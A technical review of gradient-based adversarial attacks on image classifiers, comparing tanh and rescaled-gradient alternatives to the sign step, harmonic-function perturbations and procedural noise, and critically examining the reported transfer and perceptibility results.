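The Carlini–Wagner attack applies tanh to the variable that the attacker adjusts. Other attacks adjust the pixels directly and replace the sign function, which FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD use to turn a gradient into a step. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, summarises the usual criticism that the sign discards the size of each pixel's derivative, so the attack may miss better adversarial examples. Replacing the sign can reduce the average perturbation, but the reported gains in transfer are mostly small or have another plausible cause.

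### What the sign function discards

Suppose the gradient at two pixels is (0.5, 0.1). The first pixel affects the loss five times as strongly as the second, but the sign function turns the gradient into (1, 1) and moves both equally. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, use this example to show that the sign step points 33.7° away from the gradient. For a gradient $g$ with $D$ non-zero values, the angle θ satisfies

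$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

The angle between the gradient and its sign is zero when all the gradient's values have the same magnitude, and it approaches 90° when one value out of many dominates. The angle would be about 37° for a large image if the gradient's values followed a normal distribution. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* that a sign attack on two pixels can move in only eight directions (four if neither derivative is exactly zero), and so needs more steps to reach a good point.

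But the sign step is the best possible when the loss is linear and the budget limits each pixel, so the angle alone doesn't show that the sign is a mistake. Cheng and colleagues compare the sign step with a step along the raw gradient that has the same L2 length. In the two-pixel example, one raw step raises a linear loss by 0.72α and one sign step by only 0.60α. However, the raw step moves the first pixel by 1.39α, so that pixel soon reaches its limit. After ten steps with α = ε/10, the raw perturbation is (ε, 0.28ε) and has raised the loss by 0.53ε, while the sign perturbation has raised it by 0.60ε. Following the gradient's direction can therefore help only if the loss curves, or if the attacker wants something besides a higher loss on the source model, such as better transfer or a smaller perturbation.

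### AI-FGTM

The Adam iterative fast gradient tanh method (AI-FGTM), from *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, is meant to achieve both. At each step the attacker adds the new gradient $g_t$ to one running total and its square to another, separately for every pixel value:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \mu_1 g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \mu_2 g_t^2,$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_t + \alpha_t \tanh\Big(\lambda\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\delta}\Big) \Big\}.$$

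The two totals are modelled on those in the Adam optimiser, although Adam uses decaying averages, which give older gradients less weight. The recommended settings are μ₁ = 1.5, μ₂ = 1.9 and λ = 1.3, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The argument for tanh is that the sign function wastes perturbation by giving a full step even to pixels with very small gradients. Like the sign function, tanh limits large values to ±1, but it leaves values near zero almost unchanged.

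Dividing $m$ by the root of $v$ in AI-FGTM removes most of the information about gradient size. On the first step, $m$ is $1.5g$ and the root of $v$ is about $1.38|g|$, so their ratio is ±1.09 for every derivative well above δ. The tanh then gives ±0.89, which makes the first step a sign step at 89% of full strength. On later steps, the ratio depends on how consistent a pixel's gradients are from step to step. If the gradient stays the same for ten steps, the ratio grows to 3.4 and the tanh is practically 1. If it reverses on the second step, $m$ is zero and the pixel stays where it is. AI-FGTM therefore makes smaller changes mainly to pixels whose gradients keep reversing, not to pixels whose gradients are small.

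The step sizes $\alpha_t$ grow during the attack and add up to ε. With the published settings and ε = 16 levels, they rise from about 0.9 levels on the first step to 1.9 on the tenth, whereas I-FGSM uses 1.6 throughout. Since tanh is always below 1 in magnitude, the perturbation never quite reaches ε.

Many transfer attacks blur the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of slightly shifted copies of the image. In a change unrelated to the sign function, AI-FGTM shrinks this kernel from the baseline's 15-by-15 to 9-by-9, on the grounds that a wide blur destroys detail in the gradient.

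The main test used 1,000 images, ε = 16, ten steps and four undefended source models attacked together. The best combination also included random resizing and a form of momentum that looks one step ahead. It fooled six defended models 89.3% of the time on average and three with stronger defences 82.7% of the time, while the equivalent sign-based combination managed 83.7% and 75.1%. The paper reports that mean perturbation fell by nearly 20%. With a single source model, the average SSIM (a similarity score based on local image statistics, where 1 means identical) rose from 0.77 to 0.82.

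Adding the changes step by step shows where the improvement comes from. This ablation uses the six defended models and a simpler combination without the look-ahead.

| Version | Mean success (%) | Mean perturbation (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and momentum | 82.0 | 10.46 |
| Tanh replaces the sign | 82.4 | 9.14 |
| Adam-style totals replace momentum | 83.6 | 9.20 |
| Both replacements | 83.1 | 7.86 |
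| Both, with smaller kernels | 86.5 | 7.82 |
| Both, with smaller kernels and growing steps | 88.0 | 8.11 |

The tanh raises success by 0.4 percentage points on its own but lowers it by 0.5 when added to the Adam-style totals. In both cases it reduces the mean perturbation by about 13–15%. The smaller kernels and the growing steps account for 4.9 of the six points gained overall. A sign attack might benefit just as much from a 9-by-9 kernel, but the ablation doesn't test that combination. The growing steps put more weight on the later steps, when the tanh is closer to 1, so some of their 1.5-point gain may come from the larger perturbation.

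The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues tested AI-FGTM with one source model and without the gradient blur. AI-FGTM averaged 36.3%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, and scored lower on all thirteen models and defences. The benchmark limits only the largest change to any pixel, so its scores don't reflect AI-FGTM's smaller average change. Together, the two experiments suggest that the tanh makes perturbations smaller with little loss of transfer, but does not improve transfer.

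### Rescaling the raw gradient

Cheng and colleagues removed the sign function and multiplied the gradient by a single number, which preserves its direction until pixels reach their limits and are clipped. In the fixed version, the number gives each step the same L2 norm as a sign step. In the adaptive version, the attacker chooses the number so that the pixel value with the $K$-th smallest gradient magnitude moves by exactly α. Pixel values with larger gradients move further. A larger $K$ gives shorter steps and less clipping.

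Without momentum, the fixed version raised I-FGSM's transfer success by 9.8 points and the adaptive version raised it by 18.7, averaged over several source and target models. With momentum, the fixed version gave no noticeable gain on undefended models and the adaptive one gave 3.3 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fixed version's lack of gain to accumulated gradients so large that most pixels end up clipped. But the fixed version divides the gradient by its length, so the gradient's size can't matter. A more likely reason is that momentum changes direction slowly, so the same pixels keep moving until they reach the limit.

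Longer steps may account for some of the adaptive version's lead. Cheng and colleagues set $K$ to 120,000 for undefended targets, out of 268,203 values per image, so about 55% of the values move by more than α at each step before clipping. I-FGSM with α = ε/10 can't take these longer steps, so a pixel whose gradient reverses even once cannot finish at its limit. A sign attack with a larger α would have been a useful control. They also chose $K$ from success rates on the target models, which a black-box attacker couldn't do in advance. When they combined the method with momentum, blurring, resizing and rescaled copies of the image, the gain against a hardened Inception v3 disappeared, with success rates of 67.3% for the sign, 66.7% for the fixed version and 67.2% for the adaptive one.

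Yuan and colleagues also multiply the gradient by a single number, but a small network can set that number for each image and each step. To train these networks, they pick two source classifiers at random for each training image. The first supplies the gradient. The network for that step takes the current image and the gradient and outputs the scale factor, which the attack uses to update the image. They then adjust the network to increase the second classifier's loss on the new image. The network therefore learns step sizes that work on a model other than the one that supplied the gradient. An attacker with only one source model must use a fixed factor.

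They report better transfer than sign attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with fewer steps and smaller perturbations. They also offer a proof that the method should transfer better, based on an observed link between transfer and how perturbed pixels interact. The proof leaves out clipping, which is a serious omission. Without clipping, the raw direction would do better on a linear loss at equal L2 length, but clipping can reverse this, as in the two-pixel example.

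The staircase sign method is an intermediate option that keeps the sign but weights each pixel according to the size of its gradient. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, it averages 31.4%, compared with 27.7% for I-FGSM. Another, SMI-FGRM, rescales the gradient on a logarithmic scale and averages it over points near the image, reaching 53.9%. VMI-FGSM also samples nearby points but keeps the sign, and it reaches 52.7%, so the sampling probably matters much more than the rescaling.

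### A hidden variable that may leave the budget

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, investigated why simply deleting the sign from PGD makes it weaker. Writing $d$ for the perturbation, the plain raw-gradient version is

$$d_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(d_t + \alpha \nabla L(x+d_t)\big).$$

They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255 and a separately tuned step size for each method. After seven steps, the sign version had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the limit of the budget. The raw version had pushed only 59.1% there and left many values almost unchanged, because raw gradients vary greatly in size. Larger steps would move those values but push others far past the limit, and clipping would then erase the differences in how far they had crossed it.

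Their remedy, raw gradient descent (RGD), stores a hidden variable $h$ without clipping it:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha \nabla L\big(x + \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(h_t)\big), \qquad d_T = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(h_T).$$

Suppose the budget is 8 levels and a pixel receives three updates of +12, +10 and −5. In the plain version, the pixel's change goes to 8, stays at 8 and then drops to 3, because clipping has discarded the 14 levels by which the first two updates exceeded the budget. The hidden variable goes from 12 to 22 to 17, so the pixel's change stays at 8 throughout.

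RGD is a reparameterised attack because it computes the perturbation by clipping $h$ to the budget. Unlike the tanh change of variables, it applies the gradient at the clipped image directly to $h$. The chain rule would give $h$ no gradient outside the budget, the same flaw as in clipped descent. When the search starts from zero, $h$ is α times the sum of all the gradients so far. RGD is therefore closely related to momentum that never decays, except that it clips the sum instead of taking its sign.

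RGD is slightly stronger than PGD in white-box attacks. Across 19 combinations of model and budget, it matched PGD in two and lowered accuracy further in the other 17, by at most 1.2 points. The gap shrank as the number of steps grew from 5 to 20. These small differences are consistent with Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD.

Transfer improves more. The table gives success rates in per cent on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 source, ε = 16/255 and ten steps.

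| Model attacked | PGD | Raw gradient, clipped at each step | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.6 | 42.8 | 81.1 |
| VGG-19 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| Inception v3 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50, hardened | 22.0 | 26.8 | 27.5 |

Without the hidden variable, the raw gradient transfers far worse than the sign to ordinary models, though better to the hardened one. With it, RGD beats PGD on all four targets. But RGD sums all past gradients while PGD uses only the current one, so the hidden variable may help mostly by adding momentum. A comparison with MI-FGSM, which also uses momentum, would help test this, but Yang and colleagues did not include one. RGD also needs more tuning, since its step-size search ran from 1 to 30,000 or more, whereas PGD's candidates were all between 0.2ε and 2ε.

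### An adaptive matrix in place of the sign

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from an identity. If $V$ is a diagonal matrix holding the squared gradient values, then

$$\mathrm{sign}(g) = V^{-1/2} g .$$

A sign attack is an ordinary gradient attack in which each pixel $i$ has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks, which is unhelpful near a maximum. A pixel that is 0.3α below its best value jumps to 0.7α above it, then keeps oscillating between those two values.

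Their attack, AdaMI, replaces the current squares with a running average. It builds the momentum total $m$ as in MI-FGSM, with a decay factor that shrinks over time, and then takes the step

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, m_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{t}}\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\delta}} \Big\},$$

counting steps from $t = 1$. With β = 0, the scaling is the sign function again. Adam-type methods average the squares of the gradients, while AdaMI averages the squares of the momentum. For a loss that is concave within the budget, Tao and colleagues prove that the average of the images visited approaches the maximum at the best possible rate, which sign attacks do not guarantee. Their case for concavity is that the loss is higher at the adversarial example and the budget is small, but neither fact implies it. The attack also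 returns the last image, not the average covered by the theorem.

They tested AdaMI on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-34 source, ε = 8/255 and ten steps. Compared with MI-FGSM, it raised success on Inception v3 from 36.8% to 38.4%, on a Swin transformer from 26.0% to 28.0%, and on a hardened Inception-ResNet from 15.1% to 15.5%. Adding the matrix to NCS, a much stronger attack that samples gradients around the image, raised success on Inception v3 from 62.8% to 64.5%. For two other strong attacks, VMI-FGSM and PGN, the gain on that model was 0.6 points or less.

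The paper describes AdaMI's perturbations as about as hard to see, but the Fréchet inception distance (FID) it reports rose from 30.3 to 34.6. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The matrix adds about 14% to MI-FGSM's running time, while NCS takes nearly fourteen times as long for its 26-point gain on Inception v3. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaMI's improvement is marginal in some cases, and explain that it is designed to maximise the source model's loss, while transfer also depends on other things. The gain was larger in white-box attacks on PrismVLM, a model that answers questions about images, where accuracy fell to 21.5% under AdaMI and 26.0% under MI-FGSM.

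In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, an overlapping team (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) went further and let each pixel's step size shrink but never grow. They report that I-FGSM's transfer success from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 falls from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty, which they attribute to step sizes that do not decay. Their change raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but lowered that of NCS (also called MEF) on a vision transformer from 65.3% to 58.7%. They also multiplied the basic step size by 2 to 4, chosen by grid search, so the results do not separate the effect of shrinking steps from that of starting with larger ones. In AI-FGTM's ablation, by contrast, growing steps raised success.

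Optimising the source model's loss more effectively is unlikely to fix poor transfer. In the 2026 experiments, AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, fooled the ResNet-50 source on 99.5% of images but Inception v3 on only 13.9%. I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 18.5%, although its sign steps are supposed to make it the worse optimiser.

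## Harmonic functions: smooth perturbations with learned coefficients

The tanh attacks and the replacements for the sign function let the attacker change each pixel separately. In *Harmonic Adversarial Attack Method* (HAAM), Heng, Zhou and Jiang (2018) instead lay one smooth pattern over the whole image and learn around ten numbers that determine its shape. They wanted to allow a large ε, for better transfer, without the speckled noise that a large FGSM perturbation produces. HAAM transfers better in most of their comparisons, but much of its lead may come from how they grouped and counted the examples.

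### Laplace's equation and edges

A function $h(x,y)$ is harmonic if it satisfies Laplace's equation at every point:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} = 0.$$

Wherever the function curves upwards in one direction, it must curve downwards by the same amount in the perpendicular direction.

A standard edge detector, the Laplacian filter, computes nearly the same sum on an image. At each pixel it adds the four neighbouring values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero on a flat area or a steady ramp, and large beside a sudden step. Since the filter is linear, its response to an altered image $I + \varepsilon h$ is

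$$\Delta(I + \varepsilon h) = \Delta I + \varepsilon\,\Delta h = \Delta I .$$

A harmonic perturbation therefore leaves the edge map unchanged. By contrast, FGSM with ε = 8 can raise a pixel by 8 levels and lower its four neighbours by 8, which changes the filter's response by 64 levels. Human vision is very sensitive to edges, so Heng and colleagues expected people to tolerate harmonic perturbations better.

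Complex numbers provide a convenient supply of harmonic functions. Heng and colleagues rescale the pixel coordinates to run from −1 to 1 and treat each position as a complex number $z = x + iy$. A complex function $f(z) = u + iv$ is analytic if it satisfies the Cauchy–Riemann equations:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial v}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial y} = -\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}.$$

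Differentiating the first equation with respect to $x$ and the second with respect to $y$ gives $u_{xx} = v_{xy}$ and $u_{yy} = -v_{xy}$, which add up to zero. The real part of any analytic function is therefore harmonic, and so is the imaginary part. Weighted sums of polynomials, exponentials and sines of $z$ are analytic, so an attacker can take the real part of such a sum and learn the weights.

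For $f(z) = z^2$, expanding $(x+iy)^2$ gives $x^2 - y^2 + 2ixy$, so the pattern is the real part, $x^2 - y^2$. Its second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are 2 and −2, which sum to zero. With ε = 16, the midpoints of the left and right borders become 16 levels brighter, the midpoints of the top and bottom borders become 16 levels darker, and the centre and corners stay the same.

The largest changes fall on the border because a harmonic function always reaches its maximum and minimum on the boundary of its region. This is a disadvantage for an attack, since the object is usually nearer the middle. In the $z^2$ pattern, no pixel in the central quarter of the image changes by more than 4 levels. The root-mean-square change over the whole image is about 42% of ε, whereas FGSM changes nearly every value by the full ε.

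### Scaling and learning the pattern

Before adding the pattern, the attacker stretches it to run exactly from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{2\,(h - h_{\min})}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}} - 1, \qquad I' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(I + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big).$$

This acts as a bounding function, because no change can exceed ε and the attacker only has to clip values that leave the valid pixel range. It also makes some parameters redundant. Adding a constant to $h$ raises $h$, $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ equally, so the constant cancels. In Heng and colleagues' example polynomial, $\theta_1 z^2 + \theta_2 z + \theta_3$, this means the gradient for $\theta_3$ is always zero. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number also has no effect, so if the coefficients are real, only the signs of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and the ratio between them affect the image.

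The scaling also rules out some perturbations that might be useful. It always changes some pixel by +ε and another by −ε, whatever the coefficients, so the attacker cannot keep every change below ε or brighten the image uniformly. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), whose later attack *SmoothFool* blurs perturbations, found that adding a well-chosen constant to each colour channel, which HAAM cannot do, could fool a classifier on about half of CIFAR-10's small images.

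The attacker learns the coefficients by gradient descent on the log-probability of the true class, backpropagating through the scaling and the harmonic function. Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive factor doesn't change the perturbation, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the coefficient vector. Each step therefore increases the vector's norm, and later steps of the same size change the perturbation less.

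The attacker can combine a polynomial and a sine with learned weights, and can also learn five numbers that rotate, stretch and shift the coordinates. The learning rate is 0.1 for these five numbers and 10 to 20 times higher for the coefficients. In the grey version (HAAM-g), all three colour channels share one pattern, while the colour version (HAAM-c) learns a pattern for each. The search stops as soon as the source model misclassifies the image, which probably hurts transfer, as with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0.

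### Unequal stretching breaks the equation

Rotating or shifting a harmonic function leaves it harmonic, and so does stretching both axes by the same factor. But HAAM learns a separate factor for each axis, anywhere between 0 and 10. For $g(x,y) = h(s_x x,\, s_y y)$, the Laplacian is

$$\Delta g = s_x^2 h_{xx} + s_y^2 h_{yy} = (s_x^2 - s_y^2)\,h_{xx},$$

because $h_{yy} = -h_{xx}$. This is zero everywhere only if the two factors are equal or $h_{xx}$ is zero throughout. With $s_x = 2$ and $s_y = 1$, the $z^2$ pattern becomes $4x^2 - y^2$, and its Laplacian is 8 − 2 = 6. Most of the perturbations that HAAM learns with these factors are probably not harmonic.

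However, the method needs this freedom to produce even stripes. The real part of $\sin z$ is $\sin x \cosh y$, which oscillates from left to right but grows exponentially towards the top and bottom. If both axes are stretched by 10, the stripes are about 11,000 times stronger at the top and bottom borders than along the middle row. With ε = 24, the middle row would then change by at most 0.002 levels. With $s_x = 10$ and $s_y = 0.5$, the stripes are only 13% stronger at those borders than along the middle row, so they cover the image almost evenly. Heng and colleagues compare their stripe patterns to natural light and shadow.

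Violating Laplace's equation has little effect on edges. On an image 224 pixels wide, the striped pattern at ε = 24 changes the Laplacian filter's response by at most about 0.2 levels, less than the change caused by rounding pixels to whole levels. HAAM's perturbations have no visible edges because they vary slowly from pixel to pixel, and many slowly varying functions that do not satisfy Laplace's equation would work as well.

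The final clipping is more likely to create edges. Dabouei and colleagues found that ordinary clipping makes a smooth perturbation less smooth, especially around edges and fine detail in the original image. They replaced it with a procedure that spreads each correction over neighbouring pixels.

### Transfer at equal similarity

Heng and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on undefended SqueezeNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 models. They used 5,000 images from a 2017 competition and ran FGSM, BIM (another name for I-FGSM) and HAAM at ε = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and DeepFool, neither of which has a fixed ε. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane and takes the shortest step towards it. They then pooled each attack's examples across all values of ε and grouped them by SSIM to compare transfer at similar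 visual quality.

The table gives transfer rates in per cent. The columns for individual models cover the group most similar to the originals (SSIM of at least 0.967). The last three columns give each group's mean over the three models.

| Attack | SqueezeNet | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Mean, SSIM 0.967 or more | Mean, 0.933–0.967 | Mean, 0.900–0.933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.9 | 20.8 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 36.1 | 42.0 |
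| BIM | 35.0 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepFool | 28.7 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 16.8 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 45.9 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 24.5 | – | – |
| HAAM, grey | 59.4 | 31.2 | 24.2 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 47.8 |
| HAAM, colour | 60.6 | 41.3 | 28.2 | 43.4 | 47.8 | 45.3 |

Both versions of HAAM have the best means in the most similar group, but BIM leads in the least similar one. Nearly 80% of grey HAAM's lead over BIM in the first group comes from SqueezeNet, and BIM is very slightly ahead on DenseNet-121. In the middle group, BIM reaches 49.5% on DenseNet-121, against 28.4% for grey HAAM and 35.0% for colour HAAM. Heng and colleagues describe HAAM as better whenever SSIM is above 0.933, but judging by the means, this is true only of the colour version.

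BIM also beats FGSM on average in every group, although it usually transfers less well at the same ε. The grouping probably explains this, because BIM tends to change the average pixel less than FGSM at the same ε and so can use a larger ε at equal SSIM.

HAAM benefits from the same effect much more strongly. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, and a slowly varying pattern adds almost the same value to every pixel in a patch. This changes little besides brightness, which has only a small effect on SSIM. Raising a mid-grey patch from level 128 to level 152, for example, gives a score of about 0.985. A HAAM example with ε = 24 can therefore fall in the most similar group. For FGSM and BIM, SSIM was spread almost evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the six values of ε, so their examples in that group must come mostly from the smaller values of ε.

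A larger ε helps transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of transferred examples by more than 20%, but the number that fooled the source model by less than 1%. Heng and colleagues intended HAAM to exploit this, and they credit the large magnitude of its perturbations for the transfer. Their results do not show that a harmonic perturbation transfers better than a sign-based one with the same ε. Whether their comparison is fair depends on what an attacker should hold equal, a problem that also affects comparisons of many other attacks.

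### A similarity measure that suits the method

Heng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a measure of their own, Edge-SSIM, which applies SSIM to the two images' Laplacian maps. HAAM is designed to leave these maps unchanged, so it has a built-in advantage on this measure. They conclude that HAAM transfers better than every other attack, in every Edge-SSIM group and on every target. Their transfer rates (in per cent) for the two lower groups contradict this.

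| Attack | VGG-16, 0.867–0.933 | DenseNet-121, 0.867–0.933 | VGG-16, 0.80–0.867 | DenseNet-121, 0.80–0.867 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.1 | 34.4 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| BIM | 23.1 | 39.1 | 27.2 | 31.1 |
| HAAM, grey | 38.6 | 31.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| HAAM, colour | 32.5 | 31.9 | 20.9 | 25.2 |

On DenseNet-121 in the middle group, BIM and even FGSM beat both versions of HAAM. In the lowest group, BIM beats colour HAAM on both of these models. But grey HAAM beats every earlier attack in eight of the nine combinations of group and target, so the general pattern supports it.

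Some of the figures are strange. BIM's rate on DenseNet-121 rises from 18.8% in the highest Edge-SSIM group to 39.1%, then falls to 31.1% in the lowest. Small groups or a transcription error might explain the jump. The tables do not give the number of examples in each group, so the uncertainty in any single rate is unknown.

### Images that the target gets wrong anyway

DeepFool's adversarial examples fooled SqueezeNet 28.7% of the time and DenseNet-121 9.4% of the time. The SqueezeNet rate is unexpectedly high, because DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the source model and such examples should seldom transfer. SqueezeNet might have misclassified some of these images without any attack.

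The transfer rate that Heng and colleagues cite, from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, counts only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the target model did. Of the networks they used, SqueezeNet misclassifies about 42% of unmodified ImageNet images, VGG-16 28.4% and DenseNet-121 25.4%, according to PyTorch's *torchvision.models*. DeepFool's transfer rates follow the same order.

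The competition images are probably easier than ordinary ImageNet images, because the organisers labelled them with a pretrained classifier and then checked the labels by hand (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Under the cited definition, an image also counts only if ResNet-50 classifies it correctly. Ordinary error on the images that count should therefore be below the published figures, as DeepFool's rates are. Even so, some targets may misclassify some of these images before any attack. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks with human judges, rejects this dataset partly because attackers should not gain adversarial examples "for free".

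Changes in DeepFool's rates across the Edge-SSIM groups also suggest ordinary error. On SqueezeNet the rate falls from 29.2% in the most similar group to 28.3% and then 27.2%, so larger changes to the edges did not fool SqueezeNet more often. The Carlini–Wagner rate falls further, from 50.1% to 34.2%. An attack that looks for the smallest change needs to alter an ambiguous image very little, and other models are also more likely to misclassify such an image.

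If all of DeepFool's successes on SqueezeNet are ordinary errors, and the same 28.7% error rate applies to every attack, then in the most similar SSIM group FGSM fooled only about 9% of the images that SqueezeNet otherwise gets right, and grey HAAM about 43%. Removing this shared error rate widens HAAM's lead over FGSM.

The error rate is unlikely to be the same for every attack, though, because each attack is scored only on the images that fooled its source. An attack with around ten adjustable parameters and a small ε may fool ResNet-50 mainly on images it was already close to misclassifying. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are ambiguous, and the target misclassifies half of the ambiguous images and 5% of the others without any attack. Suppose also that attacks A and B have no effect on the target. If A fools the source on only the 100 ambiguous images and B fools it on all 1,000, A's transfer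 rate is 50% and B's is 9.5%.

Heng and colleagues do not report how often HAAM fooled ResNet-50, so this kind of selection could account for anywhere from very little to most of its lead. Pooling six values of ε makes this harder to assess, because an easily fooled image can appear several times in the same group. They could have found the right error rate to subtract by running the unaltered originals of each attack's successful examples through the three targets.

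### What 14 people preferred

Fourteen people aged 19 to 25 compared pairs of adversarial images. Both images in a pair were made from the same original, one by HAAM and the other by an earlier attack. Heng and colleagues matched the two perturbations by their overall size relative to the image. They used 100 pairs for each comparison, and an attack won a pair if most of the 14 people voted that its image looked better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that HAAM won.

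| HAAM version | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 96 | 99 | 54 | 50 |
| Colour | 97 | 98 | 37 | 29 |

The overwhelming preference over FGSM and BIM is the paper's best evidence for smooth perturbations, and it doesn't depend on SSIM or on a measure designed around the Laplacian. With 100 pairs, the grey version's results against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are indistinguishable from chance. The colour version clearly loses to both, even though it transfers best in the group with the highest SSIM.

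The participants judged which image looked better, not whether they could tell it had been altered. A smooth shadow might look better than noise and still be obvious. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, report that slowly varying perturbations are visible at ε = 16/255, where many papers assume that people can't see them. Heng and colleagues also found that HAAM's perturbations look unnatural over plain backgrounds such as sky and sea at ε = 24, or at ε = 16 if the pattern is in colour. They suggest a smaller ε for such images, a grey pattern and functions without regular stripes.

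### Smoothness at the same pixel budget

Unlike Heng and colleagues, Dabouei and colleagues compared smooth and ordinary perturbations at an equal ε. Their attack uses DeepFool to find the direction towards the decision boundary, blurs it, and moves the image along the blurred direction until the classifier fails. For the transfer test, they scaled every perturbation so that its largest change was 16 levels. Without blurring, examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-101 12.6% of the time. Blurring raised this to between 15.8% and 23.5%, depending on its type and width, while success on VGG-16 stayed at 100%. For examples made on ResNet-101 and tested on VGG-16, blurring raised the rate from 15.2% to as much as 22.8%.

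This is some evidence that smoothness itself helps. But DeepFool is a weak baseline, and matching the largest change probably favours the blurred version. If an unblurred perturbation has a few high peaks, scaling them to 16 levels leaves most of its pixels with much smaller changes, while a smooth pattern with the same peak can change far more of the image.

Sharma and colleagues used a stronger baseline, momentum I-FGSM, at ε = 16/255. They found no such gain in transfer between undefended models, but a large one against adversarially trained models. They kept only the lowest 128 of the perturbation's 299 frequencies along each axis, which leaves about 18% of the components. Keeping the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies worked less well, so the gain against adversarially trained models came from the low frequencies and not merely from having fewer parameters to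 search.

HAAM's source and targets were all ordinary models. The results of Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest that smoothness alone would not have given HAAM its lead, and that the larger ε or the selection of images is a more likely cause. HAAM's patterns are much smoother than the ones they tested, so this is not certain. A test of HAAM against hardened models might have shown a clearer advantage. (Low frequencies remain popular in attacks that use image generators: *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports that its perturbations concentrate there, and *IDATA* (2026) deliberately confines its changes to them.)

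### Does learning the coefficients matter?

HAAM's search for coefficients may contribute less to its success than its choice of patterns, since random smooth patterns can also fool classifiers. Heng and colleagues did not compare learned coefficients with random ones at the same ε, although this would have taken little compute. For the real-valued quadratic without coordinate changes, the attacker can vary only one ratio and a pair of signs, so a few dozen random tries would cover most of the possible patterns.

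Random search can work well when there are few parameters. For one baseline, Dabouei and colleagues randomly shifted each image's hue and saturation up to 100 times, which fooled five ImageNet models on 90–93% of images. That attack makes much larger changes than HAAM and sometimes produces blue apples, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well random harmonic patterns would do. But since random search can succeed this often, a high success rate alone isn't evidence that gradient descent found anything random search would have missed.

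Heng and colleagues also proposed using HAAM to find natural conditions under which a model fails, since its patterns can resemble shadows or uneven exposure. Later attacks pursue this aim with parameters closer to those of real light. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) adds several light sources, each with a position, intensity and radius, whose brightness fades smoothly with distance. A bright spot in the middle of an image has its maximum away from the border, so no harmonic function could produce it. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) adjusts nine lighting coefficients and passes them to a neural network that relights the portrait.

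## Procedural noise and image filters: attacks with very few parameters

Procedural noise is texture that graphics programmers generate from short formulas. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used it to attack classifiers. Four numbers control each pattern, and the attacker needs only the model's outputs to choose them. The paper also tested whether optimising these numbers helps, which Heng and colleagues did not do for HAAM, and found that random settings fooled the classifiers on almost as many images as optimised ones.

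### One perturbation for many images

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on a large share of images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the model's label for an image, they looked for the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern and projected the result back into the budget.

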